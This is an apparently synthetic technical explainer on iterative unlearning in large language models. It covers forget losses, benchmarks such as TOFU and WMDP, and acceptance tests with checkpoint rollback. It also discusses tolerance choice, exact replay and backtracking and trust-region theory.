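# Iterative unlearning in language models with acceptance tests and checkpoint rollback

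## What unlearning is and why it damages other abilities

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer shows chosen knowledge or behaviour, without retraining it from the start. In a large language model, it changes the weights, the billions of numbers that determine the probability of each possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). Two sets of examples define the task. The forget set represents what the model should lose, such as questions and answers about a person who has requested deletion, and the retain set represents what it should keep. Retained capability, which many papers call utility, is the model's performance on everything outside the target of the request. Unlearning often damages it. One remedy is to update the weights in small steps, test the model after each step, and restore the previous weights if a test fails.

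Privacy law first motivated unlearning. The European Union's data protection regulation lets people demand erasure of their data, but deleting a record from a database does not remove it from a model that has already memorised it. Copyright is a second motive, as copyright holders have since sued model developers over training data. The third is safety, because a model that lacks hazardous knowledge cannot reveal it, even to a user who bypasses its refusals. In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) consider privacy the most viable of these uses, since a request names identifiable data. Hazardous knowledge is harder to delimit, because a model may reconstruct a deleted synthesis route from ordinary chemistry that legitimate users also need.

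### Matching a retrained model, or suppressing a behaviour

In its older and stricter sense, unlearning succeeds if the resulting model is indistinguishable, exactly or up to a stated distance, from a model trained from scratch on the training set D with the forget set F removed.

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, object that research on language models now also uses "unlearning" to mean making chosen answers less likely, scrambling the model's internal state on certain topics, or training it to refuse. They want to reserve "machine unlearning" for the strict sense. Their best example is a model trained without permission on another system's mathematical reasoning. After "unlearning", the model may fail every question in the forget set and still keep the general skill it gained from the unauthorised data.

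Almost nobody can apply the strict standard to a large model. In *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025) point out that full retraining is generally infeasible and that outside auditors cannot get the data. They settle for a looser goal, that the model no longer memorises the forget set and preserves everything else. Yoon and colleagues reply that this is still a different standard, even if the strict one is out of reach, so a paper should either name a stand-in for the retrained model or claim less. That seems right for anyone who promises deletion. A developer who only needs a model to stop answering questions about pathogens has promised something weaker and can honestly use the looser standard.

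The choice between deletion and suppression also determines what counts as damage. If the forget set contributed to some skill, a model retrained without that set would lack part of the skill, so a faithful deletion must lose that part too. A test that compares the result with the original model would wrongly count this loss as damage. If the aim is suppression, the original model is the natural reference.

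### What the benchmarks measure

The standard benchmarks use the same division. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) uses a retrained model as its reference. GPT-4 invented 200 authors and wrote 20 question-answer pairs about each. Researchers fine-tune a model on all of the pairs, then try to remove 2, 10 or 20 authors. Because the authors do not exist, the fine-tuning data is the only source of the knowledge, and retraining without the forget set takes little compute. "Forget quality" is the p-value of a statistical test that compares the unlearned and retrained models on how probable they make true answers relative to false ones. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) treats a value above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting, although failing to find a difference does not prove that there is none. "Model utility" combines scores on the remaining invented authors,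 real authors and general facts.

*MUSE* (2024) also includes a retrained model. It evaluates unlearning in six ways, including whether the model still reproduces passages word for word, whether it still answers questions about them, and whether an attacker can tell that the text was in the training data. GPT-4 wrote the questions, with instructions that each answer must appear verbatim in the passage and must not be common knowledge. Yoon and colleagues note that only the privacy measure compares the unlearned model directly with the retrained one. For memorised text and knowledge, lower scores simply count as better.

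WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, has no retrained reference model. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, chosen to be close to dangerous information without containing it. Unlearning aims to lower accuracy towards 25%, the rate expected from guessing among four options. Researchers usually pair WMDP with MMLU, a general multiple-choice test across 57 subjects, on which accuracy should not change.

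RWKU (Real-World Knowledge Unlearning) is a benchmark that tests whether a model can be made to forget famous people. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) selected 200 of them and supplied neither a forget corpus nor a retain corpus, so the original model has to generate the text for its own unlearning. The benchmark contains 13,131 probes of the targets, more than half of them adversarial, and 11,379 probes of neighbouring knowledge, such as facts about people and works linked from the target's Wikipedia page. It also includes general tests such as MMLU.

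### The penalty objective and three forget losses

Most methods that retrain the weights minimise a sum of two terms, which *Distribution Preference Optimization* (2025) writes as

L(θ) = L_f(θ) + λ · L_r(θ)

Here θ is the model's weights. The retain loss L_r is usually the ordinary training loss on the retain set, which is low when the model gives the retained text high probability. The forget loss L_f falls as the model forgets, and λ sets how much the retain loss counts. The three best-known forget losses date from 2024 or earlier, and newer methods build on them or use them as baselines.

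Gradient ascent is the oldest unlearning method. Training lowered the prediction loss on the forget set, and gradient ascent raises it again by minimising the average of log p(y|x), the log-probability of the answer y to the prompt x. That quantity has no lower bound. Zhang and colleagues show in a simple classifier that the update from an example stays roughly constant even after the model has stopped predicting its label, so the weights keep moving. They also found that language models trained with plain gradient ascent soon produce gibberish.

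Negative preference optimization (NPO) was their repair. It compares the current probability of a forget-set answer with its probability under the reference model, here the model before unlearning:

L_NPO = (2/β) · average of log(1 + (p_θ / p_ref)^β)

The gradient is that of gradient ascent multiplied by a weight, 2p_θ^β / (p_θ^β + p_ref^β). The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as the answer becomes less probable. With β = 1, an answer that has dropped to a tenth of its original probability gets a weight of about 0.18. Answers the model has already forgotten therefore contribute less to each update, which slows collapse.

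Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) acts on a model's activations, the vectors that each layer passes to the next, rather than on its output probabilities. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) describes RMU as steering the activations for forget-set text towards a single random vector of fixed length, while keeping those for retain-set text close to their values in a frozen copy of the model. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) explains that if all forget-set text produces the same vector, later layers cannot distinguish between questions, so the model must answer them alike.

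### Why an update aimed at one subject changes others

A language model uses the same weights to answer questions about virology, French history and grammar, so changing them to remove one subject affects the others. Most of the text in the forget set is also ordinary language, so a method that suppresses every token in a passage about a pathogen suppresses a lot of plain English too. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) separates the tokens that carry the unwanted knowledge from structural tokens, which no update can suppress without a loss on retained text.

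Li and colleagues saw this pattern with CUT, a forerunner of RMU. On the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr, accuracy on the biosecurity questions fell from 65.5% to 29.3%, while MMLU fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. However, the MMLU scores for virology and computer security fell steeply. The retain set was general Wikipedia text, which provided no basis for separating introductory virology from hazardous virology.

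The mechanism comes down to the angle between two vectors. The gradient of a loss is the direction in weight space in which that loss rises fastest. For a small step, the change in a loss is approximately the dot product of its gradient with the step. Suppose a model has just two weights, and

- the gradient of the prediction loss on the forget set is g_f = (3, 1);
- the gradient of the loss on the retain set is g_r = (1, 2).

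Gradient ascent moves along g_f, say by the step (0.3, 0.1). The forget-set loss rises by 3 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.1 = 1.0, as intended. The retain loss rises as well, by 1 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.5. Nobody aimed at the retain set; the damage follows from the positive dot product of the two gradients, 3 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 5. (Some papers take the gradient of the forget objective, whose sign is reversed, and so speak of conflict when the product is negative. The geometry is the same.)

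A better step exists here. The step (0.4, −0.2) also raises the forget-set loss by 1.0, and to first order it leaves the retain loss where it was. But it is longer, about 0.45 against 0.32, and the approximation holds only for short steps. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Can It Be?*, turn this into an exact condition. Let Q be the rise in forget-set loss that a step must deliver and R the greatest length it may have. A step that does not raise the retain loss exists only if

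g_f · g_r ≤ ‖g_r‖ · √(‖g_f‖² − Q²/R²)

With Q = 1, the two vectors above meet the condition once R reaches about 0.45. Below that length, every direction causes some damage. When the forget and retain sets are identical, no permitted length prevents the damage.

Several methods therefore change the direction of the update. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested one in *Modeling LLM Unlearning as an Asymmetric Two-Task Learning Problem*. It removes the part of the forget gradient that opposes the retain gradient, which produces the step (0.4, −0.2). When they applied this projection to gradient ascent with a retain loss on the biosecurity task, the model scored 53.0% on MMLU, compared with 25.1% using the plain weighted sum. The original model scored 59.8%, so the projection still left a loss of nearly seven points. To first order, it protects the average loss on a batch of retain data, but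 it does not protect abilities that the batch doesn't represent.

### Why a retain penalty sets no limit on the damage

The term λ · L_r helps protect other abilities, but it only weights damage to them against progress in forgetting. An update lowers the total whenever the forget loss falls by more than λ times the rise in the retain loss. With λ = 1, a rise of 3 in the retain loss still counts as progress if the forget loss drops by 4. The formula doesn't include a limit on how much capability the model's owner would accept losing.

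Under gradient ascent the forget loss can fall without limit, so it can outweigh any amount of damage to other abilities. *Stable Forgetting* (2025) reports that weights grow excessively even with a retain loss, and identifies the ascent term as the main cause. The NPO loss is bounded below by zero, which limits how much damage it can outweigh, but the limit is very high. The NPO loss starts at (2/β) · log 2, so the total loss cannot be lower than at the start once the retain loss has risen by more than 2 log 2 / (βλ), where λ is the weight on the retain loss. With β = 0.1 and λ = 1 the limit is 13.9, enough for the probability of a typical retained answer to fall about a millionfold.

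The right λ can change during training, so calculating it at the outset does not solve the problem either. For the two vectors above, λ = 1 holds the retain loss steady. If the retain gradient later becomes (1, 1) while the forget gradient stays the same, the break-even value rises to 2, and the retain loss increases at λ = 1. The problem is worse for a well-trained model, because its retain gradient is close to zero at the start and the penalty has almost no effect until some damage has occurred.

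Xiao and colleagues' results show that including a penalty guarantees little. All figures are percentage accuracies, and chance is 25%.

| Method | WMDP biosecurity | MMLU afterwards | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.4 | 59.8 | 44.4 | 59.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 24.7 | 24.7 | 23.4 | 26.6 |
| Gradient ascent + retain loss | 24.7 | 25.1 | 24.7 | 55.6 |
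| NPO | 27.1 | 30.8 | 34.7 | 52.9 |
| NPO + retain loss | 30.5 | 38.2 | 31.8 | 46.8 |
| RMU | 28.0 | 50.1 | 27.7 | 57.8 |

Gradient ascent with a retain loss preserved most of the model's general score when unlearning cybersecurity but destroyed it when unlearning biosecurity. When NPO was used to unlearn cybersecurity, the final MMLU score was lower with the retain loss than without it, though the model also forgot somewhat more with it.

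Tuning λ can find a good compromise for one task, but the value does not carry over to others. Zhang and colleagues varied the retain weight from 0 to 5 while removing a tenth of the TOFU authors. Utility rose throughout, whereas forget quality improved up to a weight of 2 and had worsened by 5. They used a weight of 5 to remove half the authors and 12 to remove nine tenths. They also note that users of gradient ascent often have to stop early to avoid collapse, and that the right moment varies with no discernible pattern. To keep lost capability within a firm limit, users have to measure retained capability during unlearning and compare the drop with a threshold set beforehand.

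## How the cycle of update, test and rollback works

Each change to the weights begins as a candidate update, meaning one that has not yet passed its acceptance test. The test is a rule, fixed in advance, for deciding from measurements whether to keep the candidate. Its tolerance is the largest loss of retained capability that it allows. If the candidate fails, rollback restores the last accepted checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the weights.

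1. Fix the forgetting target, the tests, the tolerance, the length of the first step and the shortest step worth trying.
2. Save a checkpoint of the current model.
3. Propose a candidate update by training for one or more steps on an unlearning loss, such as NPO with a retain loss.
4. Measure how much the candidate has forgotten and how much retained capability it has lost.
5. If forgetting has advanced and the loss is within the tolerance, accept the candidate and return to step 2. Otherwise restore the checkpoint.
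6. After a rejection, shorten the step, for instance by half, and return to step 3.
7. Stop when an accepted model meets the forgetting target, or when even the shortest step fails. The result is the last accepted model.

The cycle described here is a general scheme assembled from several papers, not a published algorithm. The idea of taking a shorter step after a rejection comes from backtracking and trust-region methods in numerical optimisation. *Not Every Change Is Necessary* (Chen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the full cycle. Its method, Propose-Then-Project Unlearning, tests candidate updates on the actual model and tries a smaller change after a failure. Other methods use only part of the scheme. SCRUB, for example, has a Rewind step that returns to an earlier saved model.

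The cycle differs from the penalty objective in its stopping rule. Minimising the penalty objective's weighted sum always produces a final model, however damaged. The cycle can end with a model that still works well but retains much of the unwanted knowledge. Its owner must then either accept more damage or find a better direction for the updates.

### What to test, and how often

An acceptance test protects only the abilities it measures. A limit on the overall MMLU score, for example, would have missed the steep fall in virology that Li and colleagues reported. Averages hide such losses because a 20-point drop on one of 20 tests lowers the mean by only one point. A separate limit for each ability avoids this.

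The subjects closest to the removed topic need the most testing. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, recommends tests on related facts as well as on retained tasks. It also warns that a fixed set of tasks can miss damage, since newly generated probes have revealed gaps in knowledge that the standard tasks did not cover. *RippleBench* (2025) arranges questions by their distance in meaning from the removed topic, which shows how far the damage spreads. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) tests more broadly, with 13 scores covering knowledge, mathematics, programming, common sense, truthfulness and instruction following.

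Drift is a cheaper measure. It is the change in the model's output probabilities on text unrelated to the forget set, and researchers usually measure it by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D(θ) = average over contexts s of Σ_y p_ref(y|s) · log( p_ref(y|s) / p_θ(y|s) )

The sum runs over every possible next token y, and p_ref belongs to the reference model, which the test compares with the candidate. Measuring drift doesn't require an answer key, and it can reveal a change before the model gets any question wrong. However, some drift is harmless, such as when the model shifts probability to a synonym, so a low limit on drift may block harmless updates.

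Forgetting also needs a test, with wording that did not appear in the updates. In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, Yang and Yeung (2026) taught invented facts to nine open models with under 2 billion parameters each, using five random seeds per model. In each of the 45 runs, the model learned four facts to be forgotten and four to be kept, mixed with Wikipedia text. They also trained a reference model on the same stream without the facts to be forgotten. They then applied several unlearning methods, producing 820 candidate models.

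Some candidates closely matched the retrained reference on the phrasings used in training, so a test on those phrasings would have accepted them. On new paraphrases, however, their loss on the supposedly forgotten facts averaged 2.82 nats below the level for facts that a model has never learned. (A nat is the unit of log-probability with natural logarithms, so 2.82 nats is a factor of about 17 in probability.)

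Rewording the test questions does not catch everything either. Yang and Yeung also built models by leaving the knowledge intact and subtracting 10 from the scores of the tokens in the forbidden answers. In 12 of the 45 runs, such a model passed every test that examined only its outputs.

Frequent testing limits the damage that can build up undetected, but it takes time. If one round of tests takes as long as 50 training steps, testing after every step makes the run 51 times as long, while testing after every 100 steps makes it 1.5 times as long. With the longer interval, however, a failure discards 100 steps, including any good ones. A sensible compromise is to run a small test on every candidate and the full set of tests at longer intervals. *RippleBench* is a practical example of testing at longer intervals, with measurements at eight successive checkpoints for each of eight unlearning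 methods.

### How much loss to tolerate

*General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) uses an explicit tolerance. The researchers removed a narrow skill, finding legal moves when the king is in check, from chess models of 9.7 to 163 million parameters. From each unlearning run, they kept the state with the least of this skill among those whose background loss (the prediction loss outside the target) was at most 0.05 nats above its starting value. A rise of 0.05 nats lowers the probability of a typical correct token by about 5%. Before the removal, matched models trained with and without the skill already differed by up to 0.015 nats, so the tolerance was about three times that difference. The rule selects a state after the run and does not include retrying with a smaller step.

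The tolerance in that study applies to the change from a measured starting point. Yang and Yeung's results show why an absolute threshold is risky. They first required a loss of at most 0.5 nats on the retained facts. Even before unlearning, the models failed this test in 41 of 45 runs because they had never learned the facts that well; their median loss was 1.20 nats. The retrained reference failed in 34 runs.

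Losses on individual facts also vary between retrainings of the same reference model. One reference was rebuilt three times for each of the five model families, and the 90th percentile of the difference in loss ranged from 0.82 to 2.92 nats across families. If the aim is to match a retrained model, a per-fact tolerance much smaller than these differences would often reject a second retraining.

With thresholds set relative to the reference and widened to allow for this noise, 38 of the 820 candidates passed, compared with 3 under the fixed thresholds. But 29 of the 38 came from the family with the noisiest retraining and therefore the loosest tolerance. When Yang and Yeung applied a tolerance of 0.82 nats to every family, only 4 candidates passed. Noise may justify a wide tolerance that still lets poor models through. Sampling error in the tests causes a similar problem.

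### Which model to compare with: a worked example

The choice of reference model determines whether the tolerance limits the total damage or only the damage per step. Let x be the progress in forgetting, and suppose that the damage to retained capability is

R(x) = 4x²

Treating the retain loss as quadratic is reasonable near the start, where the retain gradient of a well-trained model is close to zero. The tolerance is 0.01 and the first trial step is 0.4. After each failure, the program restores x = 0 and halves the step.

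| Trial step | Damage | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.64 | rejected |
| 0.2 | 0.16 | rejected |
| 0.1 | 0.04 | rejected |
| 0.05 | 0.01 | accepted |

Now suppose the test always compares the candidate with the original model. The accepted step has used up the whole tolerance, so any further step along this route fails. The model stays at x = 0.05, even if it is still far from the forgetting target. It could get closer only by moving in a direction that does less damage for the same amount of forgetting.

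If the test instead compares the candidate with the last accepted model, the count starts again from zero after each success. A step of length s from position x adds the damage

4(x + s)² − 4x² = 8xs + 4s²

For any x, the damage added by a step of size s falls below 0.01 once s is small enough, so some further step always passes. If each accepted step uses the full tolerance, the total damage after n steps is 0.01n, and solving 4x² = 0.01n gives x = 0.05√n. After a hundred steps, each correctly passed by its test, the model is at x = 0.5 with total damage of 1.00, which is 100 times the tolerance for a single step.

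In medical regulation, gradual decline through a series of approvals is called bio-creep. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) simulated successive updates to diagnostic software and found that bio-creep occurred regularly under approval policies without guaranteed error rates. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) attributes bio-creep to the errors of individual tests, which accumulate over time. Neither study involves unlearning. The worked example shows that decline can occur even without test errors, because the permitted losses add up.

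A firm limit on total damage therefore needs a fixed reference, normally the original model, and Chen, Gong and colleagues measure drift against it. Comparing each update with the last accepted model is still a useful second check, because it shows when a single update uses up most of the damage still allowed. Without access to the original, one could divide the total limit in advance, for example into 100 steps with a tolerance of 0.0001 each. In the worked example, this again stops progress at x = 0.05.

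If the aim is deletion rather than suppression, the owner also has to estimate how much capability the model would lose if it were retrained from scratch without the data, and add that to the tolerance.

### Ways of undoing an update

The simplest way to roll back is to save all the weights and load them again. For a model of 8 billion parameters with 16 bits per weight, that takes 16 GB. Continuing training properly also requires the optimizer's state. Adam, the usual optimizer, keeps two running averages for each weight, which add 64 GB at 32 bits each. Many systems also keep a 32-bit master copy of the weights, which adds another 32 GB, so a complete checkpoint can take 112 GB. The cycle needs only the latest accepted checkpoint, plus the original weights if the tests use them.

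Another option is to store only what the update changed. *Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) describes two versions. The first stores the difference between the new and old weights, and subtracting it from the new weights later restores the old ones up to rounding error. The second uses exclusive-or to record which bits changed. If a stored number goes from 1010 to 1100, the record is 0110, and applying that record to 1100 gives back exactly 1010. Either record takes up as much space as the weights unless the update leaves many weights unchanged or the differences compress well.

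A removable adapter leaves the original weights unchanged. It is a small set of extra weights that modifies the output of the model's layers, and only these extra weights are trained. *On the Structural Limitations of Weight-Based Neural Adaptation* (Konduru, 2026) tested removal on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. After full removal, the divergence from the original model's outputs was below one millionth. Models with directly altered weights did not recover, but that result was certain in advance because Konduru had kept no copy of their earlier weights. Direct changes are just as reversible when a checkpoint has been saved.

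Removing an adapter undoes all the unlearning it contains. To undo only the latest step, the program must restore the adapter's weights from before that step. If the finished product includes a separate adapter, anyone who can detach it gets the unwanted knowledge back. Merging the adapter into the main weights before release prevents it from being detached.

Interpolation gives a partial return. If θ_a is the last accepted model and θ_c the rejected candidate, the program can try

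θ(t) = θ_a + t · (θ_c − θ_a), with t between 0 and 1

In the worked example, setting t = 1/8 reduces the rejected step of 0.4 to an accepted step of 0.05 without new training. The mixture still needs its own test because, in a real model, the damage may not shrink steadily as t decreases. When Yang and Yeung mixed the weights of a model before unlearning with those of its retrained reference, the share of mixtures that passed their forgetting test rose steadily as the mixtures got closer to the reference. Konduru removed an adapter gradually and reports that the KL divergence first climbed as high as 18.6, but these results deserve little weight because they include a value of 9.63 for a related measure that cannot exceed 0.69.

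| Method | What to store | Size for 8 billion parameters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full checkpoint | weights, with or without optimizer state | 16 to 112 GB | exact |
| Bit differences | changed bits | 16 GB, or about 1.5 GB if the update changes 3 of 32 layers | exact |
| Arithmetic differences | changes in value | the same | exact up to rounding |
| Adapter | an earlier adapter of, say, 40 million weights | 0.08 GB | exact if the main weights stay frozen |
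| Interpolation | accepted and rejected weights | 32 GB | partial |

The sizes for differences and adapters count only the weights. The optimizer's state also matters because Adam's next step depends on earlier gradients. One of its running averages typically keeps 90% of its old value at each step and takes 10% from the new gradient. After a 20-step candidate, about 88% of that average comes from those 20 steps. If the program restores the weights but not the average, the next attempt starts largely in the rejected direction. The second average, which scales the step for each weight, usually keeps its history much longer.

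The random state determines which examples come next and which parts of the network are randomly switched off during training. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026), a study of which weights to edit during unlearning, restored the weights, the optimizer, the learning-rate schedule, the position in the data and the random-number generator together, so every continuation from a checkpoint differed only in the weights it was allowed to change. In the cycle, restoring all of these means that a second attempt differs only in its step length. Some change is needed, because an exact repeat would produce the same candidate and fail again.

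### Returning to a checkpoint from before the unwanted data

Rollback within the cycle undoes a step of unlearning, so it brings back a little of the unwanted knowledge but does no other harm. Going back to a checkpoint made before the model learned the unwanted data removes that knowledge completely, along with everything else the model has learned since.

Yang and Yeung designed their training stream to show how going back to an earlier model differs from unlearning. The model saved before training on the invented facts had a loss of 6.6 nats on the facts to be kept, compared with 2.4 for the retrained reference, which corresponds to a probability about 67 times lower. The design guaranteed this result, because the old model had never seen those facts. They note that going back would have solved the problem trivially if the stream had taught only the facts to be forgotten.

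An old checkpoint can still be useful as a source of information. In one comparison, one method trains the current model to imitate the old checkpoint on forget-set prompts and an earlier version of itself on retained ones. On the training phrasings, this and similar methods came about twice as close to the retrained reference as gradient ascent and NPO did. But new paraphrases exposed remaining knowledge in 77% to 87% of the candidates from methods that use a training loss, including this one. Methods that changed the weights directly removed the knowledge more consistently across phrasings but did more damage to the retained facts.

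Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Past*, also work directly on the weights, with a method they call Model State Arithmetic. They take a checkpoint θ₀ from before the model saw the forget set and train it on the forget set alone, which gives θ₁. The difference, θ₁ − θ₀, is the forget vector, an estimate of how those examples change a model that has not seen them. They then subtract it from the final model θ_D:

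θ_new = θ_D − α · (θ₁ − θ₀)

The number α sets how much to subtract. If retained examples are available, a second vector, computed similarly from a sample of them, can be added to protect other knowledge. The method requires the forget set, a suitable old checkpoint, and a record of when the model was first trained on the data. It does not require retraining on the rest of the corpus, and the computation it needs grows with the size of the forget set.

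Rezaei and colleagues tested the method on OLMo-2-7B, an open model with published checkpoints from its training on about 4 trillion tokens. They used the benchmarks TOFU, MUSE's books task and RESTOR. RESTOR trains a model on false statements about real people and things, then measures whether unlearning brings back the correct answers. For TOFU, GPT-4o judged whether each answer about a forgotten author was closest in meaning to the retrained model's answer, the true answer or a false one. All scores are percentages.

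| Model | TOFU: forgotten authors, matches retrained model | TOFU: retained authors | RESTOR accuracy | MUSE: knowledge of retained books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 14 | 94 | 37.6 | 62 |
| Checkpoint at 500 billion tokens | 31 | 64 | 45.7 | 51 |
| At 2,207 billion | 40 | 85 | 46.2 | 45 |
| At 3,691 billion | 44 | 85 | 47.3 | 63 |
| At 3,859 billion | 45 | 83 | 47.6 | 59 |
| Immediately before exposure | 42 | 82 | 47.8 | 65 |
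| Retrained without forget set | 99 | 100 | 49.8 | 67 |

A checkpoint from a few hundred billion tokens before the exposure worked about as well on TOFU as one from immediately before it. The oldest checkpoints were clearly worse on TOFU and MUSE but still recovered most of the lost accuracy on RESTOR. Rezaei and colleagues suggest that false statements leave an unusually distinctive trace in the weights, which even a much earlier checkpoint can capture. On Llama-3.1-8B, the method raised RESTOR accuracy from 44.3% to 64.0%, compared with 48.5% for NPO and 64.8% for a model never trained on the false statements.

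The method also reduced accuracy on retained authors in TOFU from 94% to 82% with the latest checkpoint, whereas RMU left it at 94%. However, RMU matched the retrained model's answers about forgotten authors in only 8% of cases, because it often refused to answer. On these figures, RMU looks better for suppression, and the forget vector looks better for imitating a retrained model. The vector could also supply candidates for the cycle, with α as the step length to reduce after a failed test.

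The checkpoint must predate the unwanted data. In a further experiment, Rezaei and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model on TOFU, then on about 20 million tokens of ordinary web text, and then applied unlearning. Forget quality was 0.70 with the instruction-tuned checkpoint from before TOFU, well above the usual threshold of 0.05, but about one billionth with a checkpoint from after TOFU and before the web text.

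### Replaying the training without the forget set

Exact replay also starts from an old checkpoint, but it repeats the later training instead of estimating its effect. In *Unlearning at Scale*, the training program writes a 32-byte record for each small batch of examples. The record identifies the examples and their order, the random seed, the learning rate and the optimizer step. To delete data, the operator loads a checkpoint, with its optimizer state, from before the program first trained on any of the examples to be forgotten. The program then repeats the recorded training, replacing those examples with blank entries of zero weight.

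The blanks keep every batch in its original shape and position. Abdullah X also tried leaving the examples out of their batches, and packing the remaining examples into new batches. In a 160-million-parameter model, both methods produced different weights from the recorded run with blanks. "The model trained without these data" can therefore refer to several models, so a claim of exactness has to specify which one.

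With blanks, replay matched a separate reference run in every bit of the weights, and the optimizer states matched too. This held for Pythia models of 160 million and 2.8 billion parameters and for a Llama model of about 1 billion. In the largest test, Abdullah X removed 1,013 of 20,256 training records. The replay and reference runs shared most of their code, so an error common to both would have gone unnoticed. Exact replay also requires the same hardware and software, running in a mode that gives identical results every time. Each experiment briefly trained an existing model further on a single graphics processor. The experiments do not show that replay stays exact across the thousands of processors used to train a large model from scratch.

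For the 2.8-billion-parameter model, the log took 4.1 MB, including the list of examples, while one checkpoint took 11.1 GB. Twenty complete checkpoints of an 8-billion-parameter model could take about 2.2 TB. Checkpoints may also contain the data that someone wants deleted, so an operator who promises full erasure has to deal with them too.

Computing time depends on how early in training the first example to be forgotten appears. When all the examples came late, the 160-million-parameter run had to repeat 41% of its steps. If m examples are scattered at random through a long run, the expected share to repeat is about m/(m + 1) even with a checkpoint right before the first one, which is half the run for one example and 95% for 20. A request to forget scattered examples took 3,136 seconds on the 2.8-billion-parameter model, nearly as long as the 3,183 seconds of original training.

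Exact deletion does not necessarily change a model's output. On TOFU, the scores for forgotten authors hardly differed before and after replay. Abdullah X had not measured how well the model originally learned those authors, so the comparison cannot show whether replay caused forgetting. For urgent requests, the paper proposes a quick approximate update, then tests for leaked data and lost capability, and a full replay if any test fails.

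## What theory says about accepting and rejecting updates

The cycle's basic guarantee is that the final model passes the acceptance test, provided that the original model passes and the test always measures lost capability against that original model. This follows because every accepted candidate has passed, and rollback after a failure restores a model that passed earlier. The guarantee holds for any model size, any loss and any method of proposing updates.

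However, it covers only what the test measures. Suppose a test limits the average loss on two abilities, grammar and history, whose loss gradients are (3, 0) and (−1, 4). The average gradient is (1, 2), the same as the retain gradient in the earlier two-weight example. To first order, the step (0.4, −0.2) does not change the average loss, but it raises the loss on grammar by 1.2 and lowers the loss on history by 1.2.

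The search can also miss the best model despite the guarantee. For example, the damage might rise to 0.02 along a path through weight space, then fall to 0.005 at a model that meets the forgetting target. With a tolerance of 0.01, a search that takes short steps would stop before the peak. A long step might jump past it, but the cycle shortens its steps after a rejection, which makes it less likely to reach the better model.

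The harder problems concern progress: whether an acceptable step exists at all, and whether a series of such steps can reach the target.

### Armijo backtracking

Backtracking starts with a fairly long step in a chosen direction and shortens it until the loss falls by enough. The usual definition of "enough" comes from the mathematician Larry Armijo. Let F be the loss to reduce, g its gradient at the current weights θ, and p a direction that leads downhill, so that g · p is negative. The program accepts the step length t if

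F(θ + tp) ≤ F(θ) + c · t · (g · p)

Otherwise it multiplies t by a fixed factor, often one half, and tries again. A straight-line forecast predicts a change of t · (g · p). The constant c, between 0 and 1 and commonly 0.0001, is the share of the predicted fall that must occur.

Requiring only that the loss does not rise is too weak, because such a test can accept steps forever without reducing the loss. For example, if F(x) = x² and the starting point is x = 1, the downhill direction is p = −2. A step with t = 1 lands on x = −1, where the loss is the same, and the next step returns to x = 1. Armijo's rule rejects the first step, and half of that step reaches the minimum at x = 0.

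A short enough step always passes if the gradient of F changes by at most L per unit of distance. In that case

F(θ + tp) ≤ F(θ) + t · (g · p) + (L/2) · t² · ‖p‖²

As t shrinks, the positive last term shrinks faster than the negative middle one, so every step length up to 2(1 − c) · |g · p| / (L‖p‖²) passes. Backtracking finds such a length without requiring the value of L, which is useful because L is hard to calculate for a neural network.

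If p is the negative gradient and F has a lower bound, repeated steps drive the gradient towards zero, though they may still end in a poor local minimum. The gradient-ascent forget loss has no lower bound, so the rule could keep accepting updates indefinitely.

Unlearning adds a second condition,

R(θ + tp) ≤ R(θ₀) + τ

where R is the retain loss, θ₀ the original model and τ the tolerance. While the current model is strictly inside the limit, a short enough step meets both conditions. Once the model is at the limit, every short step in a direction that raises the retain loss fails, as happened at x = 0.05 in the worked example. Accepted steps can also become so short that they lead nowhere. If each one uses half of the remaining tolerance, the cycle can accept updates for ever without reaching its target.

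Both conditions also assume exact measurements. When the program estimates F from a different random batch before and after the step, a very short step may change the loss by less than the switch between batches does.

### The trust-region ratio

Backtracking keeps the direction and changes only the length. A trust-region method recalculates the whole step after a rejection. It approximates F around the current weights w by a quadratic function,

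m(p) = F(w) + g · p + ½ · pᵀHp

where H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives. Among the steps no longer than a radius Δ, the method chooses the one that minimises m. It then compares the actual improvement with the predicted one:

ρ = (F(w) − F(w + p)) / (m(0) − m(p))

If ρ is at or above a threshold η₁, the method accepts the step. Otherwise, it rejects the step and shrinks the radius. If the forecast is very good, with ρ above a higher threshold, the method also widens the radius for the next step.

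For example, let F(x) = −x + ½x² + ½x³ and start at x = 0. The quadratic approximation omits the cubic term. With a radius of 1, the best step is 1 and the predicted fall is 0.5, but the loss doesn't change, so ρ = 0 and the method rejects the step. With a radius of 0.5, the predicted fall is 0.375 and the actual fall is 0.3125, so ρ is about 0.83, well above a typical threshold. In more than one dimension, a smaller radius also turns the step towards the direction of steepest descent.

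### Certified unlearning with a trust region

*A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift* (Guo and Cao, 2026) uses this ratio to approximate retraining. Its F is the loss on the retained data plus a penalty on large weights. The method doesn't test forgetting during the run. If the steps end near the minimum that retraining would reach, the deleted examples have lost their influence. In the experiments, the method accepts a step when ρ is at least 0.1, halves the radius when ρ is below 0.1, and doubles it when ρ is at least 0.9. The radius is also capped at a multiple of the gradient's length divided by L, which here is a local estimate.

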